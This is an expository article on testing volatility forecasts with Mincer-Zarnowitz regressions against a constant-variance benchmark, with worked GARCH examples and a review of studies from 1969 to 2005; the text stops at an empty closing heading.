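# Mincer-Zarnowitz Regression Tests of Volatility Forecasts Against a Constant-Variance Benchmark

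## What a volatility forecast predicts and what it has to beat

A volatility forecast predicts how widely the price of a share, a currency or another asset will swing over a coming period. Banks need one to judge how much they might lose by tomorrow evening, and option traders need one to set a price. The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, which the economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed in 1969 for economic forecasts in general, is a standard way to check such predictions. It fits a straight line through pairs of forecasts and outcomes. A volatility forecast has to beat the simple prediction that the coming period will be as volatile as the average one, or the forecaster has added nothing, however elaborate the model. Showing an improvement takes more care than it would for a rainfall forecast, because nobody can observe volatility itself, even afterwards.

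### Returns, and why large ones come in spells

Volatility is calculated from returns. A return is the change in an asset's price over a period. Econometricians usually take the change in the logarithm of the price, as Andersen and Benzoni (2008) do in *Realized Volatility*, and multiply it by 100. The result is very close to the percentage change. For example, a price that falls from 100 to 99 has a return of −1.005. The variance of the return is the average squared distance between the return and its mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which most people in markets call volatility.

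The mean return hardly matters over a single day. An index that gains 10% a year gains about 0.04% a day, and 0.04 squared is 0.0016, while the variance of a broad share index's daily return is about 1 (a standard deviation of 1%). Most papers therefore set the mean to zero, which makes the variance equal to the expected squared return.

Averages of this sort hide large changes in volatility. In a calm week an index might move by 0.3%, −0.4%, 0.2%, −0.5% and 0.4%, which gives an average squared return of 0.14. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell about 12% in four days (Fortune, 2025). The average squared return over those days was at least 10, about seventy times that of the calm week, however the fall was divided among them. The index then rose 7.6% in three days, from 4,982.77 on Tuesday (MarketBeat's table of closing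 prices) to 5,363.36 on Friday (KOB, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 4/11/2025*, 2025).

Volatility clustering is the tendency of large moves to follow large moves, in either direction, and of small moves to follow small ones. Bollerslev (2023), in *The story of GARCH*, credits the best-known statement of it to Benoît Mandelbrot in 1963. The effect is modest from one day to the next, but it lasts. In ten years of daily data for a portfolio of American shares and bonds, Engle's *GARCH 101* found a correlation of 0.21 between one day's squared return and the previous day's, and the correlation was still 0.083 at a distance of fifteen days.

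### Two variances

Because of clustering there are two variances to keep apart. The long-run variance is the average over all periods, calm and turbulent together. The conditional variance of period t, written σ²_t, is the variance of that period's return given what people knew before the period began. With a mean of zero,

σ²_t = E[ r²_t | F_(t−1) ],

where r_t is the return and F_(t−1) stands for the information available at the end of period t−1: past returns at the least, and possibly other things. The volatility forecast h_t is a prediction of σ²_t. A perfect forecast would equal it in every period.

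A forecast that always equals the long-run variance can be right on average and badly wrong on a given day. Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Volatility and Correlation Modeling for Financial Market Risk Management*, simulated a common bank method for estimating the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. The method estimates this threshold from the last 250 daily returns, so it hardly reacts to changes in volatility. The 1% figure was correct over the whole simulation, but on some days the true chance of a worse loss was as high as 10%.

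### Standing in for something nobody can see

The conditional variance is an expectation, and expectations leave no record. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain has the same difficulty: the next day it has rained or it has not, and no instrument can go back and read off the 30%. The way round it is a volatility proxy, v_t, an observable quantity that stands in for σ²_t. Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, ask one thing of a proxy, that it be conditionally unbiased:

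E[ v_t | F_(t−1) ] = σ²_t in every period.

A conditionally unbiased proxy has errors that average zero whatever the circumstances beforehand. A proxy that always equalled the long-run variance would fail this condition. It would be right on average over the years, but too high in every calm spell and too low in every turbulent one. Anyone who had watched the market the day before could have predicted those errors.

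The simplest proxy for the conditional variance, σ²_t, is the squared return. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, write the return as r_t = σ_t·z_t, where z_t is a random shock with mean zero and variance one. Then r²_t = σ²_t·z²_t, and since z²_t averages one, the squared return is an unbiased proxy for σ²_t, but a very noisy one. If the shocks are normally distributed, the squared return is less than half the conditional variance on about 52 days in 100 and more than four times the conditional variance on about one day in twenty. Even if prices swing widely during the day, the squared return is zero when the market closes where it opened. In the 1990s, this noise made good forecasts look almost useless.

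A better proxy is the realised variance, the sum of the squared returns over short intervals within the day. Andersen and Bollerslev used five-minute returns on two dollar exchange rates, which trade around the clock and so supplied 288 returns a day. Andersen and Benzoni show that if volatility is constant within the day and the mean return is negligible, the error of a realised variance built from n intervals has a variance of about 2σ⁴/n. The daily squared return is the case n = 1, so its typical error is 1.41 times the true variance σ². With the 78 five-minute intervals of an American stock-market day, the typical error is 0.16 times σ². Much shorter intervals introduce another error, because over a few seconds the gap between buying and selling prices outweighs the real price movement.

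The conditional variance σ²_t cannot be observed, even with realised variance. As Andersen and Benzoni stress, realised variance measures the variation that took place, whereas σ²_t is the variation expected beforehand, and a surprise announcement at noon can make the two differ widely. Realised variance is still at least approximately unbiased for σ²_t, but the unbiasedness does not hold for square roots. With normal shocks, the absolute return averages only 0.80 of the standard deviation, so an analyst who checks the square root of a perfect variance forecast against absolute returns will find the forecast too high.

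### GARCH(1,1)

Most forecasts in this literature come from one model or its relatives. GARCH stands for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, the last word being the statistician's term for a variance that changes. Bollerslev wrote the first version as a doctoral student, extending a model that Engle had published in 1982, and his own paper followed in 1986. The simplest form, GARCH(1,1), is

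σ²_t = ω + α·r²_(t−1) + β·σ²_(t−1).

The variance for the coming period is the sum of a constant ω, α times the latest squared return and β times the variance for the period just ended. If α + β is below one, the long-run variance is ω/(1 − α − β), and the forecast is a weighted average of the long-run variance, the latest squared return and the last period's variance. Engle gives the example of a trader who knows that the S&P 500's long-run daily standard deviation is 1%, forecast 2% for today, and then saw a return of 3%. With weights of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08 on the squares of these three numbers, the new forecast is a standard deviation of 2.08%.

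For a full update take ω = 0.05, α = 0.10 and β = 0.85, the values that Patton and Sheppard use in their simulations. The long-run variance is 0.05/0.05 = 1. Suppose that today's conditional variance is also 1 and that the market falls 3%. Tomorrow's variance is

0.05 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.80,

a standard deviation of 1.34%. If tomorrow's return is then 2%, the variance for the day after is 0.05 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.85 × 1.80 = 1.98. A quiet day brings it down again, though only by a little, since 85% of the old variance carries over. Left alone, the forecast drifts back towards 1, which limits how far ahead it is of any use.

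These values are realistic. Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann (1998), in *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management*, call an α of 0.10 and a β of 0.85 typical of daily returns. Andersen and Bollerslev fitted the model to five years of exchange rates and estimated α and β at 0.104 and 0.844 for the yen against the dollar, and at 0.068 and 0.898 for the Deutschmark. Bollerslev says that nobody believes the model is literally true, but that more complicated models have had surprising difficulty in beating it.

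### The constant-variance benchmark

The constant-variance benchmark is the forecast that variance always equals its long-run average, so with the numbers above, h_t = 1 every day. This is the best guess for a forecaster who has no information about whether today belongs to a calm or a turbulent period. Any other constant gives a larger average squared error. If c is the constant and v̄ is the average of the proxy v_t, the average of (v_t − c)² equals the variance of v_t plus (v̄ − c)², which is smallest when c = v̄.

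The constant-variance benchmark is a special case of the GARCH(1,1) model it competes with, obtained by setting α = β = 0. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that if volatility has no dynamics, a constant forecast is optimal. The benchmark differs from the rolling standard deviation that many practitioners compute from, say, the last 22 days of returns. The rolling figure changes with recent events, so it is a crude volatility model and is harder to beat.

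The constant-variance benchmark is harder to beat than it sounds. In 1994, Kenneth West and Dongchul Cho compared a constant-variance model with GARCH and other models on exchange rates. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Value at Risk* (1999), they found GARCH only slightly more accurate one week ahead and little difference between the models at longer horizons.

### Keeping score

A model will fit the data it was estimated on better than it predicts later data, because estimation also fits random noise in the sample. Out-of-sample evaluation guards against this by judging forecasts only on periods not used in estimation. Andersen and Bollerslev estimated their exchange-rate models on data from October 1987 to September 1992 and judged the forecasts on the 260 weekdays that followed.

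The most common score for a volatility forecast is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (v_t − h_t)², where lower is better. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, shows that the forecast with the lowest expected MSE is the conditional variance itself, even when the proxy is as noisy as the squared return. Here are five invented days, starting with the 3% fall from the worked example.

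| Day | Return (%) | Squared return | GARCH(1,1) forecast | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.00 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.00 |

The MSE is 15.05 for the GARCH forecast and 15.22 for the constant. About 85% of each comes from the first day, when the two forecasts were identical. On the other four days, each forecast was closer twice. We can't tell from these five days whether the GARCH forecast is better or was just lucky, and the same question arises with several hundred days.

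Statisticians account for luck by testing a hypothesis, such as that variance is constant. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as inconsistent with the hypothesis as the observed data, if the hypothesis were true. By convention, a p-value under 5% is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. Christoffersen and colleagues used 6,327 daily observations of the Dow Jones Composite index and marked the days when the return fell outside a fixed band of two standard deviations either side of zero. If volatility were constant, the marked days would be scattered at random. Instead they clustered, and the p-value for random scatter was very low for returns over periods of up to a week.

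A test's size is how often it rejects a true hypothesis, which should be 5% of the time for a test run at the 5% level. Its power is how often it rejects a false one. Patton and Sheppard argue that noise in the volatility proxy will probably reduce a test's power but should not distort its size, at least in large samples. In their simulations, which used the same GARCH values as the worked example, power rose substantially when they replaced the squared return with a realised variance, even one built from thirty-minute returns.

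## 1969 to 1990: Regressing outcomes on forecasts, and the hypotheses this can test

The regression that econometricians now run on volatility forecasts began as a way of marking predictions of American output, consumption and investment. It is

v_t = a + b·h_t + e_t,

where v_t is the outcome, h_t the forecast and e_t whatever the line leaves unexplained. Least squares chooses the intercept a and the slope b that make the sum of the squared e_t as small as possible.

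An analyst can test two hypotheses with this line. The zero-slope hypothesis is b = 0, with no restriction on a. If it holds, outcomes are no higher on average after a high forecast than after a low one, and the forecast explains nothing that the mean does not. The calibration hypothesis is a = 0 and b = 1. If it holds, outcomes average 2 after a forecast of 2 and 0.5 after a forecast of 0.5, so a user can rely on the forecast without adjusting it. An analyst can easily reject both hypotheses for the same forecast, which is evidence that the forecast is informative but miscalibrated.

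### From Theil's scatter diagram to the regression

The idea of regressing outcomes on forecasts grew out of a chart in Theil (1960), *Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making*. It covered 134 forecasts by the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, a government office that used a system of equations to predict the next year's economy. The chart plotted predicted percentage changes against the changes that followed, with a diagonal line marking perfect forecasts. The Bureau did better than two naive methods, one predicting no change and the other a repeat of last year's change. But it underestimated the change in 65% of its forecasts and overestimated it in 24%. Theil fitted the line P = 0.7A, meaning that the predicted change P was on average 70% of the actual change A.

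Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, adopted the diagram, crediting Theil, but reversed the regression. They put the outcome on the left and the forecast on the right, because forecasts are meant to predict outcomes and are available first. If a forecast is as good as possible, each outcome equals the forecast plus an unforeseeable surprise, so outcomes vary more than forecasts do. Regressing outcomes on forecasts then gives a slope of one, but regressing forecasts on outcomes gives a slope of Var(h)/Var(v), which is below one. With a noisy volatility proxy, this second slope could be 0.1 even for a perfect forecast. Mincer and Zarnowitz noted that good economic forecasts likewise underestimate changes, and that this is not in itself a defect.

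Mincer and Zarnowitz studied eight sets of forecasts, several hundred predictions in all, by business economists, corporations, banks and financial magazines. They called a forecast unbiased if its average equalled the average outcome, and efficient if its errors were uncorrelated with the forecasts, which makes the slope one. A forecaster can add a constant if the forecasts are always too low, and can stretch them away from their mean if they are too low when the outcome is high and too high when it is low. The fitted line makes both corrections, so a + b·h_t is the recalibrated forecast.

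They used an F-test of the joint hypothesis that a = 0 and b = 1, to be followed after a rejection by separate tests of the mean and the slope. The joint test rejected for most of the annual forecasts they tabulated, which covered 1953 to 1963, though with only ten or eleven years of data they counted results at the 10% level and even marked those at 25%. The main fault was bias, since the forecasters had underestimated national product and consumption. The slopes were all a little below one, except for a slope of 0.605 for business investment in plant and equipment.

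Mincer and Zarnowitz distinguished calibration from quality. In a footnote, they refused to call unbiased and efficient forecasts "optimal" because such forecasts may still ignore information the forecaster could have known. The constant-variance benchmark is the extreme case, since no correction can improve it even though it carries no information about any particular day.

Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, describe the regression as a linear version of the reliability diagram, a chart on which meteorologists plot average outcomes against forecasts. Because the regression fits a straight line, it can miss that outcomes are higher than forecast after both very low and very high forecasts.

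### The two F statistics

An F statistic measures how much worse a line fits the data when a hypothesis restricts its intercept and slope. Both tests start from the mean squared error of the fitted line, which is (1 − R²)Var(v). R² is the share of Var(v), the variance of the outcomes, that the line explains. All variances are averages over the n periods in the evaluation sample.

Imposing b = 0 turns the line into a constant, and the best constant is the mean of the outcomes, with an MSE of Var(v). The statistic is

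F = (n − 2) × [Var(v) − (1 − R²)Var(v)] / [(1 − R²)Var(v)] = R²(n − 2)/(1 − R²).

The zero-slope test is therefore a test that R² is zero. Imposing a = 0 and b = 1 turns the line into the forecast as issued, with its own MSE, and removes two free coefficients instead of one:

F = [(n − 2)/2] × [MSE − (1 − R²)Var(v)] / [(1 − R²)Var(v)].

The zero-slope test compares the fitted line with the mean, and the calibration test compares the fitted line with the forecast. Neither compares the forecast with the mean, which is the comparison that matters when choosing between a GARCH model and a constant variance.

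The two statistics differ widely in the 1969 data. For one set of forecasts of gross national product (GNP), Mincer and Zarnowitz reported an R² of 0.972 over eleven years and a calibration F of 3.85. That R² implies a zero-slope F of 0.972 × 9/0.028, or about 312. This F is so large because GNP rose almost every year, and anyone who predicted growth would have explained most of the variance. For this reason, Mincer and Zarnowitz considered R² a poor measure of accuracy, useful at best for relative comparisons.

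Variance has no such trend, and R² for a daily volatility forecast is often a few percent. In a large sample this is enough to reject zero slope. With n = 1,000, an R² of 0.4% puts the F statistic above its 5% critical value of about 3.85. With 250 observations, about a year of trading days, R² has to reach about 1.5%. A forecast can therefore have a significant F while explaining almost nothing, because F grows with the number of days as well as with the strength of the relationship. These critical values also assume that the regression errors are independent and have constant variance, and neither is true of volatility regressions.

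The zero-slope F test does not detect two other kinds of forecast error. R² is a squared correlation, so it does not depend on the sign of b, and a forecast that is systematically high before calm days and low before turbulent ones gets the same R² as its mirror image. A one-sided test of b against zero removes that problem. R² also stays the same if someone multiplies every forecast by a nonzero constant or adds a constant to it. For example, if an analyst forgets to convert annual variances into daily ones, every forecast is about 252 times too large (the usual number of trading days in a year), but the zero-slope F is unchanged.

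The calibration test would easily detect the mistake, but it has little power against forecasts that hardly vary. Suppose a forecast has the right mean, a slope of 0.4 and a variance of 0.001, while the outcomes have a variance of 2.5. Over 1,000 days, the calibration F is about 0.07, against a critical value of 3.00. The forecast is nearly useless, and its movements are two and a half times as large as they should be, but they are too small for the test to detect the miscalibration.

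### Splitting the mean squared error

To compare the forecast itself with the mean, take the MSE apart. Write v̄ and h̄ for the two averages and call v̄ − h̄ the bias. Each error is then

v_t − h_t = (v̄ − h̄) + (v_t − v̄) − (h_t − h̄).

Square this and average over all periods. The products with the bias vanish, because deviations from a mean average zero, and what remains is

MSE = bias² + Var(v) + Var(h) − 2Cov(v, h).

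The least-squares slope is b = Cov(v, h)/Var(h), so the covariance equals b·Var(h), and

MSE = Var(v) + bias² − (2b − 1)Var(h).

Adding and subtracting b²Var(h), which equals R²Var(v), gives the form in the 1969 chapter:

MSE = bias² + (1 − b)²Var(h) + (1 − R²)Var(v).

Mincer and Zarnowitz called these the mean, slope and residual components. Shifting every forecast by the bias removes the mean component. Rescaling the shifted forecasts around their mean so that b = 1 then removes the slope component. The residual component is the error that remains after both adjustments, and no linear adjustment can reduce it.

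Theil had also split the MSE in another way, which some software still uses. The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients*, a guide for university teachers, gives its three parts as the squared bias, the squared difference between the standard deviations of outcomes and forecasts, and a remainder that depends on their correlation. Clive Granger and Paul Newbold argued against this split in 1973, because nobody should expect an optimal forecast to vary as much as the outcome it predicts. This objection is decisive for volatility. If a perfect forecast has a variance of 0.25 and the proxy has a variance of 2.5, the MSE is 2.25, and the term for unequal standard deviations makes up 52% of it, which wrongly suggests a serious fault in the forecast. The Mincer-Zarnowitz version assigns the whole 2.25 to the residual.

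The constant-variance benchmark, set at the average of the evaluation sample, has an MSE of Var(v). From the second-last formula, the forecast has a lower MSE only if

(2b − 1)Var(h) > bias².

Even an unbiased forecast, then, beats the constant only if the slope exceeds one half. Suppose that variance averages 1 and the forecast for tomorrow is 2. If b = 0.4, outcomes after such a forecast average 1.4, which is 0.4 from the constant and 0.6 from the forecast. The forecaster correctly predicts above-average variance, but a forecast of 1 would be more accurate on average. If b = 0.6, outcomes average 1.6, which is closer to the forecast than to the constant.

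A calibrated forecast, with b = 1 and no bias, always beats the mean by exactly Var(h) in mean squared error, so one that varies more is more informative. When b is below one half, more variation makes the forecast worse.

### An example in which the tests and the MSE disagree

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 days of forecasts h and squared returns v. Both average 1, with Var(v) = 2.5 and Var(h) = 0.25. The GARCH(1,1) model worked through earlier, with normal shocks, implies similar variances of 2.77 for the squared return and 0.26 for the conditional variance. The fitted slope is 0.4, so squared returns rise with the forecasts on average, but by less than the forecasts do.

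R² is 0.4² × 0.25/2.5 = 0.016. The F-statistic for a zero slope is 0.016 × 998/0.984, or about 16, and its p-value is below 0.0001. By this test, the forecast clearly explains something that the mean does not.

The forecast's MSE is (0.6² × 0.25) + (0.984 × 2.5) = 0.09 + 2.46 = 2.55. The constant's MSE is 2.50, so by this measure the analyst would have done better to ignore the forecast and predict 1 every day.

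Both results are correct. With a = 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, the recalibrated forecast is 0.6 + 0.4h_t, and it scores 2.46, better than the constant. The zero-slope test detects that recalibration can produce this improvement, while the calibration F of 499 × 0.09/2.46, or about 18, shows that the forecast as issued falls short of the recalibrated one.

A fitted line can never have a higher MSE than the mean on the data used to fit it, so even a forecast with no information would lower the MSE by about 2.5/999, or 0.0025, by chance. The actual reduction of 0.04, from 2.50 to 2.46, is sixteen times as large, which is roughly what an F of 16 means.

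The next table keeps everything in the example fixed except the slope. The constant scores 2.50 in every row.

| Slope b | R² | Zero-slope F | Calibration F | MSE of the forecast | MSE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.016 | 16.2 | 99.4 | 2.95 | 2.46 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 49.9 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.016 | 16.2 | 18.3 | 2.55 | 2.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.036 | 37.3 | 8.3 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
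| 1.0 | 0.100 | 110.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

With a slope of −0.4, outcomes tend to be lower when the forecast is higher, yet the F-statistic for a zero slope is the same as with a slope of +0.4. A forecast with a slope of 0.6 clearly fails the calibration test but still beats the constant. So neither rejecting calibration nor rejecting a zero slope shows whether the forecast is better than the mean.

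The same disagreement occurs in the 1969 data. One set of forecasts of the annual change in GNP had a slope of 0.676 and an R² of 0.412 over eleven years. The implied F-statistic for a zero slope is 6.3, above the 5% critical value of 5.12 for so small a sample. The slope was also well above one half. But the forecasts averaged a rise of $11.3 billion, while the actual average was $19.8 billion. This bias added slightly more to the MSE than the forecasts' information removed. Their MSE was 195.5, while a constant forecast of $19.8 billion would have had an MSE of about 187, as implied by the chapter's figures for the recalibrated error and R².

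### The mean that nobody knew in advance

Of course, nobody in 1953 could have known that GNP would rise by an average of $19.8 billion over the next eleven years. The rival in the zero-slope test is the average of the evaluation sample itself, and this is available only when the sample is over. Someone who had wanted to use a constant variance would have had to take the average of earlier data. If that earlier average is m, the constant's MSE is

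Var(v) + (v̄ − m)²,

and the forecast beats it if (2b − 1)Var(h) > bias² − (v̄ − m)².

In the worked example the forecast lost to the constant by 0.05. If the historical average had been 1.3 instead of 1, the constant would have scored 2.59 and the forecast would have won. A gap of 0.22 between the old average and the new one makes the scores equal. Gaps that large are common when a crisis follows a calm period. However, a GARCH model estimated on the same earlier years would share some of the error, because its forecasts drift back towards the long-run variance of those years.

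Meteorologists face the same choice of benchmark. They call the long-run average "climatology". According to *Common Verification Methods*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, a horizontal line in a scatter plot of observations against forecasts means that climatology would have predicted just as well. In *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, Murphy and Epstein (1989) split a forecast's improvement in MSE over the historical average into parts, which included the correlation, two kinds of bias, and the difference between the historical mean and the sample mean.

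Mincer and Zarnowitz took more care to avoid hindsight in their benchmark than many who later used their regression. They divided the forecast's MSE by that of an extrapolation from the past values of the series. They extrapolated to 1953 from data for 1947 to 1952, then added a year of data for each later target year up to 1963. Their benchmark still used some hindsight, since they chose the number of past values in each equation by looking at the results for the whole period.

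They also worked out that the mean is the best extrapolation, and so the hardest simple benchmark to beat, only if a series is entirely random. If each value depends on the one before, a benchmark that uses recent values does better. Volatility clusters, so by their standard a rolling average of recent squared returns would be a fairer benchmark than a constant. Their example of plant and equipment spending shows the difference. The forecasts had an R² of 0.667 over ten years, which gives a zero-slope F of 16, and an MSE of 8.6. The mean would have had an MSE of 13 or 14, but mechanically extrapolating past values gave 3.5, much better than the forecasters did.

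Recalibration also depends on hindsight. One set of consumption forecasts had an MSE of 100.7, against 35.3 for the extrapolation. Correcting both for bias and slope reduced the MSEs to 11.8 and 31.4, and Mincer and Zarnowitz concluded that a forecast could have a larger MSE than a benchmark and still contain more information. But they had estimated a and b from the same years whose forecasts they were correcting.

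By the 1980s the joint F-test of a = 0 and b = 1 had become the standard test for bias in economic forecasts, and economists used it to judge whether people's expectations were rational. Webb (1987), in *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, asked whether a forecaster who failed the test could have used the estimated bias to improve later forecasts. The quarterly inflation forecasts that the forecasting firm Wharton Econometrics published from 1970 to 1984 failed at the 1% level. Webb estimated a and b from the first 25 quarters, corrected the next forecast, and repeated this with one more quarter of data each time until there were 32 corrected forecasts. Their typical error was slightly larger than that of the published forecasts, because the coefficients were not stable enough for past estimates to help. Webb acknowledged that this might be an accident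 of the small sample, and complained that people who reported bias rarely checked whether correcting for it would have improved the forecasts.

In the volatility example, Webb's result means that 2.46 is what the forecast could have achieved with the right a and b. An analyst who had to estimate them from earlier data would do worse, and even a small loss of accuracy would erase the forecast's advantage of 0.04 over the constant.

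Webb gave another reason why a sound forecast can fail the calibration test. A good forecast allows for an unlikely event that would have dramatic effects, so it looks wrong in any period when the event does not happen. Economists call this the peso problem. It affects volatility forecasts that include a small chance of a crash. Over five quiet years, these forecasts will be too high on average, and the test may reject them even though the chance of a crash was real.

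### Unbiased forecasts that fail the calibration test

Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, showed that the joint condition a = 0 and b = 1 is sufficient but not necessary for a forecast to be unbiased. Economists in the 1980s had usually made the mistake of describing a rejection of this condition as evidence of bias.

The reason is visible in the regression. Averaging both sides gives E(v) = a + b·E(h), and the forecast is unbiased if E(v) = E(h). This requires only

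a = (1 − b)·E(h).

For every slope b, there is an intercept a that satisfies the equation, including a = 0 for b = 1. In the worked example, a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and the average forecast is 1, so the forecast is unbiased, yet its calibration F is 18. On the scatter diagram, the fitted line crosses the diagonal at the average forecast but is flatter than the diagonal. To test for bias alone, an analyst can regress the errors v_t − h_t on a constant and test whether the constant is zero.

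Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, ran both tests on the same data. Regressing inflation on the bank's forecasts from four quarters earlier gave an intercept of 1.56 and a slope of 0.42, and the joint test rejected a = 0 and b = 1 with a p-value below 0.01. The average error was only 0.13 percentage points, and the test for bias gave a p-value of 0.76. The forecasts were about right on average but varied too much for the information they contained.

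A mean error of zero can also hide opposite errors that cancel out. Three quarters ahead, the bank's average error was again indistinguishable from zero. But when Seong and Lee split the forecasts by whether inflation was below or above the bank's target at the time, they found that the bank had predicted too much inflation in the first case and too little in the second.

The constant-variance benchmark also passes a test for bias if its constant is correct. The calibration test is stricter in principle, but only because it also detects errors that vary with the forecast. A constant forecast never varies, so the regression cannot estimate a slope for it.

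## 1982 to 2005: GARCH forecasts, low R² and noisy measures of volatility

In 1982 Engle published a model in which variance depends on recent shocks, and a test of whether a series needs such a model. Economists found that financial returns almost always needed one. But when they regressed later squared returns on the models' forecasts, R² was often below 5%, and some concluded that the forecasts had little practical use. Economists disagreed about how much of the low R² was due to poor forecasts and how much to noise in squared returns as a measure of volatility.

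### Engle's test of constant variance

Engle's model, ARCH, is GARCH without the β term, so its conditional variance is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last q squared shocks. If all q weights are zero, variance is constant. To test this, an analyst subtracts the mean from the returns, squares the residuals, and regresses the squared residuals on a constant and their own previous q values. The test statistic is n·R², where n is the number of observations. If variance is constant and the sample is large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom, which gives 5% critical values of 3.84 for one lag and 11.07 for five. This is a Lagrange multiplier (LM) test, which requires estimating only the constant-variance model.

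The evidence against constant variance is usually strong. In Engle's later data on American shares and bonds, the correlation between one day's squared return and the next day's is 0.21, so a regression with one lag has an R² of 0.21², or 0.044. Ten years have about 2,500 trading days, which makes n·R² about 110, well above the critical value of 3.84.

With one lag, Engle's test is nearly the same as the zero-slope test with yesterday's squared return as the forecast. The F-statistic for the same numbers is 115. Engle's test estimates its coefficients from the same data on which it measures the fit, and checks whether past squared returns have any linear relation to the next one. A forecaster has to choose coefficients beforehand, and they may not fit later data. Variance can therefore be clearly predictable while a particular forecast of it is worse than the mean.

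The LM test is also two-sided, so it can count a negative weight on past squared shocks as evidence against constant variance, although such a weight makes no sense in an ARCH model. Luger's *Testing for GARCH effects with quasi-likelihood ratios* describes later one-sided versions, which have more power because they test only for positive weights. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well GARCH and constant variance fit the data, has another problem. If α = 0, a variance that starts at its long-run level stays there whatever β is, so the data cannot determine β and the test statistic no longer has its usual chi-squared distribution.

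If the variance of the returns is constant, their order carries no information, so Luger's solution is to shuffle the returns many times and compute the likelihood ratio for each shuffled series. The test rejects constant variance if the ratio for the original order is unusually large. In simulations, it had less power than the LM tests when volatility clustering was weak, but more when clustering was stronger.

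### Strong evidence in the sample, low R² outside it

Andersen and Bollerslev also overwhelmingly rejected constant variance (α = β = 0) for both the mark and the yen in their five years of exchange rates. They then divided each squared return by its fitted variance and tested for remaining correlation at lags of up to thirty days. The statistics were 29.1 and 24.7, well below the 5% critical value of 43.8, so GARCH(1,1) had accounted for the volatility clustering within the sample.

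The usual check on a forecast was the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression with the squared return as the outcome. Andersen and Bollerslev collected the R² values that earlier researchers had reported from this regression with GARCH-type models:

| Returns | Period | R² |
|---|---|---|
| American shares, monthly | 1835–1925 | 0.067 |
| S&P 100 index, weekly | 1983–1989 | 0.039 |
| American and Japanese shares and bonds, weekly | 1977–1990 | 0.003 to 0.106 |
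| Five dollar exchange rates, weekly | 1973–1989 | 0.001 to 0.045 |
| Deutschmark against the dollar, daily | 1985–1992 | 0.024 |

Most of these researchers had estimated their models on the same data they used for the regression. Andersen and Bollerslev point out that this, if anything, makes R² too high. Their own forecasts for the 260 weekdays after the estimation period had an R² of 0.047 for the mark and 0.025 for the yen.

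Seven years of daily data contain about 1,750 observations, so even an R² of 0.024 gives an F-statistic of about 43 for the test of a zero slope. The sceptics objected that the relationship was weak, and a model that left 95% or more of the variation in squared returns unexplained seemed misspecified, or at least of little use for pricing options or measuring risk.

### West and Cho's contest with a constant variance

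West and Cho (1994), the exchange-rate study in the table, is especially relevant because it compares the constant-variance benchmark with GARCH models, autoregressive models of volatility and a nonparametric model, which imposes no particular formula on the variance. The study, *The Predictive Ability of Several Models of Exchange Rate Volatility*, appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995.

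West and Cho used weekly returns on five currencies against the dollar (the Canadian dollar, French franc, German mark, Japanese yen and British pound) over 863 weeks, from March 1973 to September 1989. Brooks and Burke (1998), who obtained the data from West, describe the design in *Forecasting exchange rate volatility using conditional variance models selected by information criteria*. West and Cho estimated each model on the first 432 weeks and forecast the variance of a single week 1, 12 and 24 weeks ahead. They then moved the 432-week window forward by one week, re-estimated the models, and repeated this to the end of the data. They used squared weekly returns as the outcomes.

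A forecaster could therefore have used the constant in this comparison at the time. It was an average over roughly the previous eight years, and it changed a little each week as the window moved.

GARCH tended to forecast slightly better than the other models only at the one-week horizon, and no model did well in the calibration test, the conventional test of forecast efficiency.

Their R² values, between 0.001 and 0.045, allowed only a slight margin. Even after recalibration, the MSE of GARCH could be at most 0.1% to 4.5% below that of the evaluation-sample mean. If each regression covered all 431 one-week forecasts, the F statistic for a zero slope ranged from about 0.4 to 20. The forecasts for some currencies thus clearly contained information, while those for others showed hardly any.

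Brooks and Burke repeated the forecasts with GARCH(1,1) for three of the currencies. Lengthening the horizon from one week to twelve increased the MSE by only 2% for the Canadian dollar, 1% for the mark and 3% for the yen. A GARCH forecast twelve weeks ahead should contain much less information than one for next week, so the small increase suggests that most of the error did not come from the model. Brooks and Burke also used a statistical criterion to choose among 186 specifications each week. The chosen models typically had an MSE 20–30% higher than GARCH(1,1), though they had a lower average absolute error at the one-week horizon.

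They left out the franc and the pound because some of the estimated models were explosive, meaning that the weights on past squared shocks and past variances summed to more than one. An explosive model's forecast moves further from its starting point as the horizon lengthens, so a constant-variance forecast would have been much safer.

In *A Utility Based Comparison of Some Models of Exchange Rate Volatility*, West, Edison and Cho (1992) compared the same kinds of models on the same currencies by the utility an investor would have got from using their forecasts. This measure penalises underpredicting variance more than overpredicting it by the same amount. GARCH tended to give the highest utility. It also did better on MSE, but less clearly, so MSE may have understated the benefit of GARCH forecasts to investors.

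The failed efficiency tests are harder to dismiss. Klaassen, who also studied exchange rates, found that ordinary GARCH forecasts were too high. A model in which the variance process switches between regimes corrected this and forecast significantly better out of sample. The sceptics were therefore partly right, since the standard model had a fault that a better one could reduce.

### What a perfect forecast would score

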